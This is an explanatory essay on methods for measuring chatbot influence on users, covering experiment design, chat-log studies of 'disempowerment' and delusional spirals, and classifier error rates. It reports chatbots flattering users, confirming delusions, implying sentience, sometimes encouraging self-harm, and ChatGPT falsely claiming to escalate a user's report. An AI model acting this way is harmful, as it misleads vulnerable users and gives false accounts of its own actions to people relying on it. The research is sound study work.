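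In a memory experiment, a language model could write a vivid account of a robbery that the participant barely remembers, and judges might take the detail as a sign of memory. In a persuasion experiment, AI-written answers could bias the result in either direction. If 10% of answers come from AI and are unaffected by the conversation, a true effect of ten points will be measured as nine. But an AI agent that has read the conversation may infer which answer the researchers expect and give it. If this shifted those 10% of answers by 20 points and no human participant changed their answer, the measured effect would be two points.

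Zindulka and colleagues logged paste attempts and window switches, and found no suspicious differences between the parts of the task done with and without AI. Such logs can reveal a person copying from a chatbot, but they are less useful against an AI agent that types its own answers. Researchers could repeat the main questions in live interviews with a random subset of participants and check whether the results agree.

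### What to ask, and when

Questions about influence reveal what a study is testing, so they should come after the questions about opinions and memories. Each answer also needs something to compare it with:

| Self-report | When to collect it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Present opinion or belief | Weeks before the conversation, among unrelated questions, and again afterwards | The same ratings from a randomly assigned comparison group |
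| Whether the person remembers a detail, only believes it, or neither | During the memory test and again after the debriefing | A description in the person's own words, and answers about matched control details |
| Where a detail or idea came from | During the memory test | The saved conversation |
| Whether the chatbot was one-sided, and separately whether it was reasonable | After the opinion and memory questions | Answers from people who used a neutral chatbot |
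| What the person used to think, and whether the chatbot changed it | Last | The opinion recorded beforehand |

Users' own reports are weak evidence of how much a chatbot changed their minds, but they are still worth collecting. Someone who has moved 20 points and sincerely recalls no change has a false belief about her own past, which researchers can measure by comparing her recollection with the earlier record.

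## Chat logs from real use

Chat logs record how people use chatbots outside experiments. In ordinary use, people may talk to a chatbot for months about a marriage, an illness or a theory of their own, and they may act on its replies. In an experiment, they usually talk to it for a few minutes about a subject the researchers chose.

A chat log rarely includes a measure of what the user believed beforehand. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show what she would have believed without the chatbot. The log ends when she closes the window, so if she then quits her job or forgets the exchange, researchers will know only if she comes back and mentions it.

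### Risky conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can study such logs on a very large scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. A single conversation seldom reveals a user's values or what she does next, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion.

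A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on four levels. For distorted beliefs, the levels were:

| Level | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Explains that headaches have many causes and recommends a doctor |
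| Mild | Flatters the user or lets small errors pass | Leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected |
| Moderate | Supports doubtful beliefs without enough caution | Agrees that a neighbour could be spying through a clicking television |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | Confirms that a dead mother is sending instructions |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

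A severe rating does not show that the user believed anything false. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Under the rating instructions, a confident "She definitely wants you" counts as a distortion because the chatbot cannot know it, though it may still be true. Researchers running a misinformation experiment can check what a participant remembers against the film, but a chat log seldom contains the facts needed to check a user's belief. The user may also have held the belief for years before mentioning it to Claude.

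When a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, the researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, which they call "actualized" disempowerment. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most of them expressed no regret. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and wrote afterwards that the words had not felt like their own. The 0.048% includes conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the 0.076% with severe potential would not give the share of severe cases in which distortion occurred.

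User ratings are a poor way to detect these cases. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with signs of actualised belief distortion received more approval than average, while those with regretted actions received less. A user who regrets sending a message can object to it, but one who has adopted a false belief usually thinks the conversation helped.

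The study counted risky patterns and did not measure benefits, so it doesn't establish Anthropic's claim, made in its summary of the study, that AI's influence in personal matters is helpful "in the vast majority of cases".

### Logs from people who describe delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. They left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

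The logs contain 391,562 messages, and two people account for 48% of them, so percentages of all messages depend heavily on those two. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 53 codes and reduced them to 28, covering flattery, emotional bonds, delusional content, mental health and harm. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of at least seven counted as a match, though some codes required at least nine.

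By this count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both written such messages and talked for longer.

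After users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. For thoughts of violence, the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 33% in one place and 17% in another. Human judges confirmed only three of ten positive labels on the codes used for all the encouragement figures, though the labels may be more reliable right after a user mentions suicide or violence.

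Because the researchers selected people who reported harm and showed signs of delusion, the logs can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are. Without logs from other heavy users for comparison, the researchers also can't tell whether this much flattery is unusual.

A chat log can be conclusive evidence of what the chatbot did. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined more than a million words of chat logs from Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review at OpenAI. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to Brooks.

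In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to work out who was influencing whom. Their data also came from 19 people, recruited by largely the same team through the same support group, so the logs are almost certainly the same ones and not independent evidence. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. If λ is the rate of fading, a fraction e^(−λ) of the effect remains after one turn, and half remains after (ln 2)/λ turns.

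| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The last column is in log-odds, so the chatbot's average influence on the user multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and its influence on its own later messages multiplies them by about three. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's own earlier messages mostly sustained its delusional ones. The statistical model also fitted the data much better with a link from chatbot to user than without one.

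That link shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but it doesn't show that they cause them. A conversation about telepathy will contain delusional messages from both sides until somebody changes the subject. The labelling may also have created part of the link. The language model that labelled each user message was also given the chatbot's previous replies, so it might have labelled a bare "Yes, exactly" as delusional only because of what the chatbot had said.

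### What a user's agreement means

Suppose a user describes a theory of faster-than-light travel, the chatbot calls it historic, and she types, "Yes, I think we've really found it." She may believe this, or she may be writing a story with the chatbot, being polite, or testing how far the flattery will go. People who judge interview transcripts have the same difficulty interpreting "I remember".

Moore and colleagues' code for delusional thinking excludes fiction, jokes, hypothetical statements and common beliefs such as astrology. But a story may have begun hundreds of messages earlier, and the model applying the code was given only three. Role-play can also turn into belief, as it did for one participant who started out writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

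Some other codes are not designed to separate belief from play. The code for treating the chatbot as sentient includes the question "Do you feel angry?", which a sceptic might ask. The code for romantic interest explicitly includes role-play. The finding that all 19 participants misconstrued the chatbot's sentience is therefore weak evidence about how many seriously believed it was sentient.

Human judges agreed only moderately about delusional content. Mehta and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53 for users' messages and 0.60 for the chatbot's, close to the 0.60 in the Irish lost-in-the-mall experiment. Better agreement would not show what users believed, because all the judges read the same ambiguous words. Mehta and colleagues state that their labels describe the content of messages, not belief.

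An interviewer can ask a participant whether she remembers an event or only believes it happened, as the Irish team did, but in a chat log usually nobody asks. A user's actions are often better evidence of what she believes than the statements she agrees with. One participant decided to notify space agencies of a supposed discovery, and another tried to create a church. People who are only playing along seldom go that far. The log contains only the user's account of what she did, but for some participants, journalists had investigated and corroborated the events.

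Researchers could therefore code chat logs the way Scoboria and colleagues coded interviews, with separate scores for agreeing with a claim, adding to it, stating a sincere belief in it, reporting having acted on it, and later taking it back.

### Counting rare conversations

Classifiers, like surveys, are bad at counting rare events, because false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a user who has adopted a delusion. A classifier detects 90% of these conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

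| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags about 11 in every 1,000 conversations, and only about 8% of those flags are correct. Reporting the flagged share as the true rate would overstate that rate almost elevenfold.

Researchers can correct the estimate if people read random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. If *f* is the share flagged, *p* the share of flagged conversations that are real cases and *m* the share of unflagged conversations that are real cases, then

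true rate = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *m*.

If the readers check 300 of the 1,089 flagged conversations and find 25 real cases, that suggests about 91 real cases among all those flagged. The 98,911 unflagged conversations contain only ten more, so a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Finding none is still compatible with nearly 300 missed cases, while finding one by luck would suggest 99. Readers can get a more precise estimate for the same effort by checking more of the conversations that scored just below the cutoff, where missed cases are most likely, and then weighting each conversation to account for its chance of selection.

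For each code, Moore and colleagues had human judges read ten messages that the model had marked as matches and ten random ones. Among the 280 random messages, the model found 49 matches and the human majority found 25, with 19 in common. The model therefore counted nearly twice as many matches as the humans overall, and it overcounted by more on some codes. For "grand significance", the humans accepted only 4 of the 13 messages that the model had counted. Applying that proportion to the reported 37.5% would reduce it to about 12%. But 13 messages are too few for a firm correction, and the humans hardly agreed with one another on this code (kappa 0.17).

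Two researchers read all 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and kept 69. This removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed, and the strict cutoff of nine made misses more likely.

Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for conditions such as vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient standard, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The researchers also deliberately included many severe cases, so the test can't be used to estimate how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary conversations.

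If the classifier rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe, its false alarms cannot exceed that share, which is far below the 1% in the example. But if false alarms made up 0.05% of all conversations, about two thirds of the severe ratings would be wrong.

The same problem affects the figure for actualised distortion. Sharma and colleagues refined those instructions until the classifier agreed with their judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. That is evidence that false alarms are a small share of all conversations, but they could still be a large share of the detections. The researchers describe their estimates as a likely lower bound because many users never return to report what happened. However, false alarms would inflate the estimates, so the true rate could be lower.

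Nobody at Anthropic read the raw conversations in the main sample. This protected users' privacy but also meant that nobody could check how many flags were correct. Researchers could do that check on conversations from users who consented to human review.

### Connecting logs to outcomes

Follow-up surveys are the most direct way to learn what users believe after a conversation. Researchers could recruit people before they start using a chatbot, record their beliefs, and get permission to read their logs and contact them later. The follow-up should include people with and without flagged conversations, and ask about claims the chatbot endorsed alongside similar claims it never mentioned. Moore and colleagues interviewed many of their participants, whose accounts corroborated the logs, but interviews after the event cannot replace an earlier measure of belief.

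Researchers can also estimate the effect of a model update when a company gives the new version to some users before others. Suppose conversations with signs of false belief rise from 8 to 12 in 10,000 among users who get the new model, and from 8 to 10 in 10,000 among those still waiting. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the best estimate of the new model's effect is an increase of 2 in 10,000 rather than the full 4.

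A change over time is difficult to explain without a waiting group. In Anthropic's feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025, about when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. But the rise was gradual, and the kinds of people who left feedback, or their willingness to confide in Claude, may have changed. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for outside researchers, including one of about 250,000 coding conversations for METR, an independent AI evaluator. The sample spanned a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. The same approach could track signs of false belief, but a simple before-and-after comparison would still lack a waiting group.

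Randomly assigning the model's behaviour gives the clearest evidence of causation. The eight-week study of covert political persuasion did this with a chatbot for everyday use and measured opinions separately. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, which found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical. A company could instead randomly give some users an added safeguard, such as a model that more readily questions grandiose claims, while the others keep the existing version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in delusions from 1 in 1,000 users to 1 in 2,000, such a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group if it could identify cases without error. If it relied on a classifier with the error rates in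 the example above, it would need about 840,000 in each group, because false alarms would hide most of the difference. Having people check every flagged case, without knowing which version the user had, would reduce the number to roughly 52,000.
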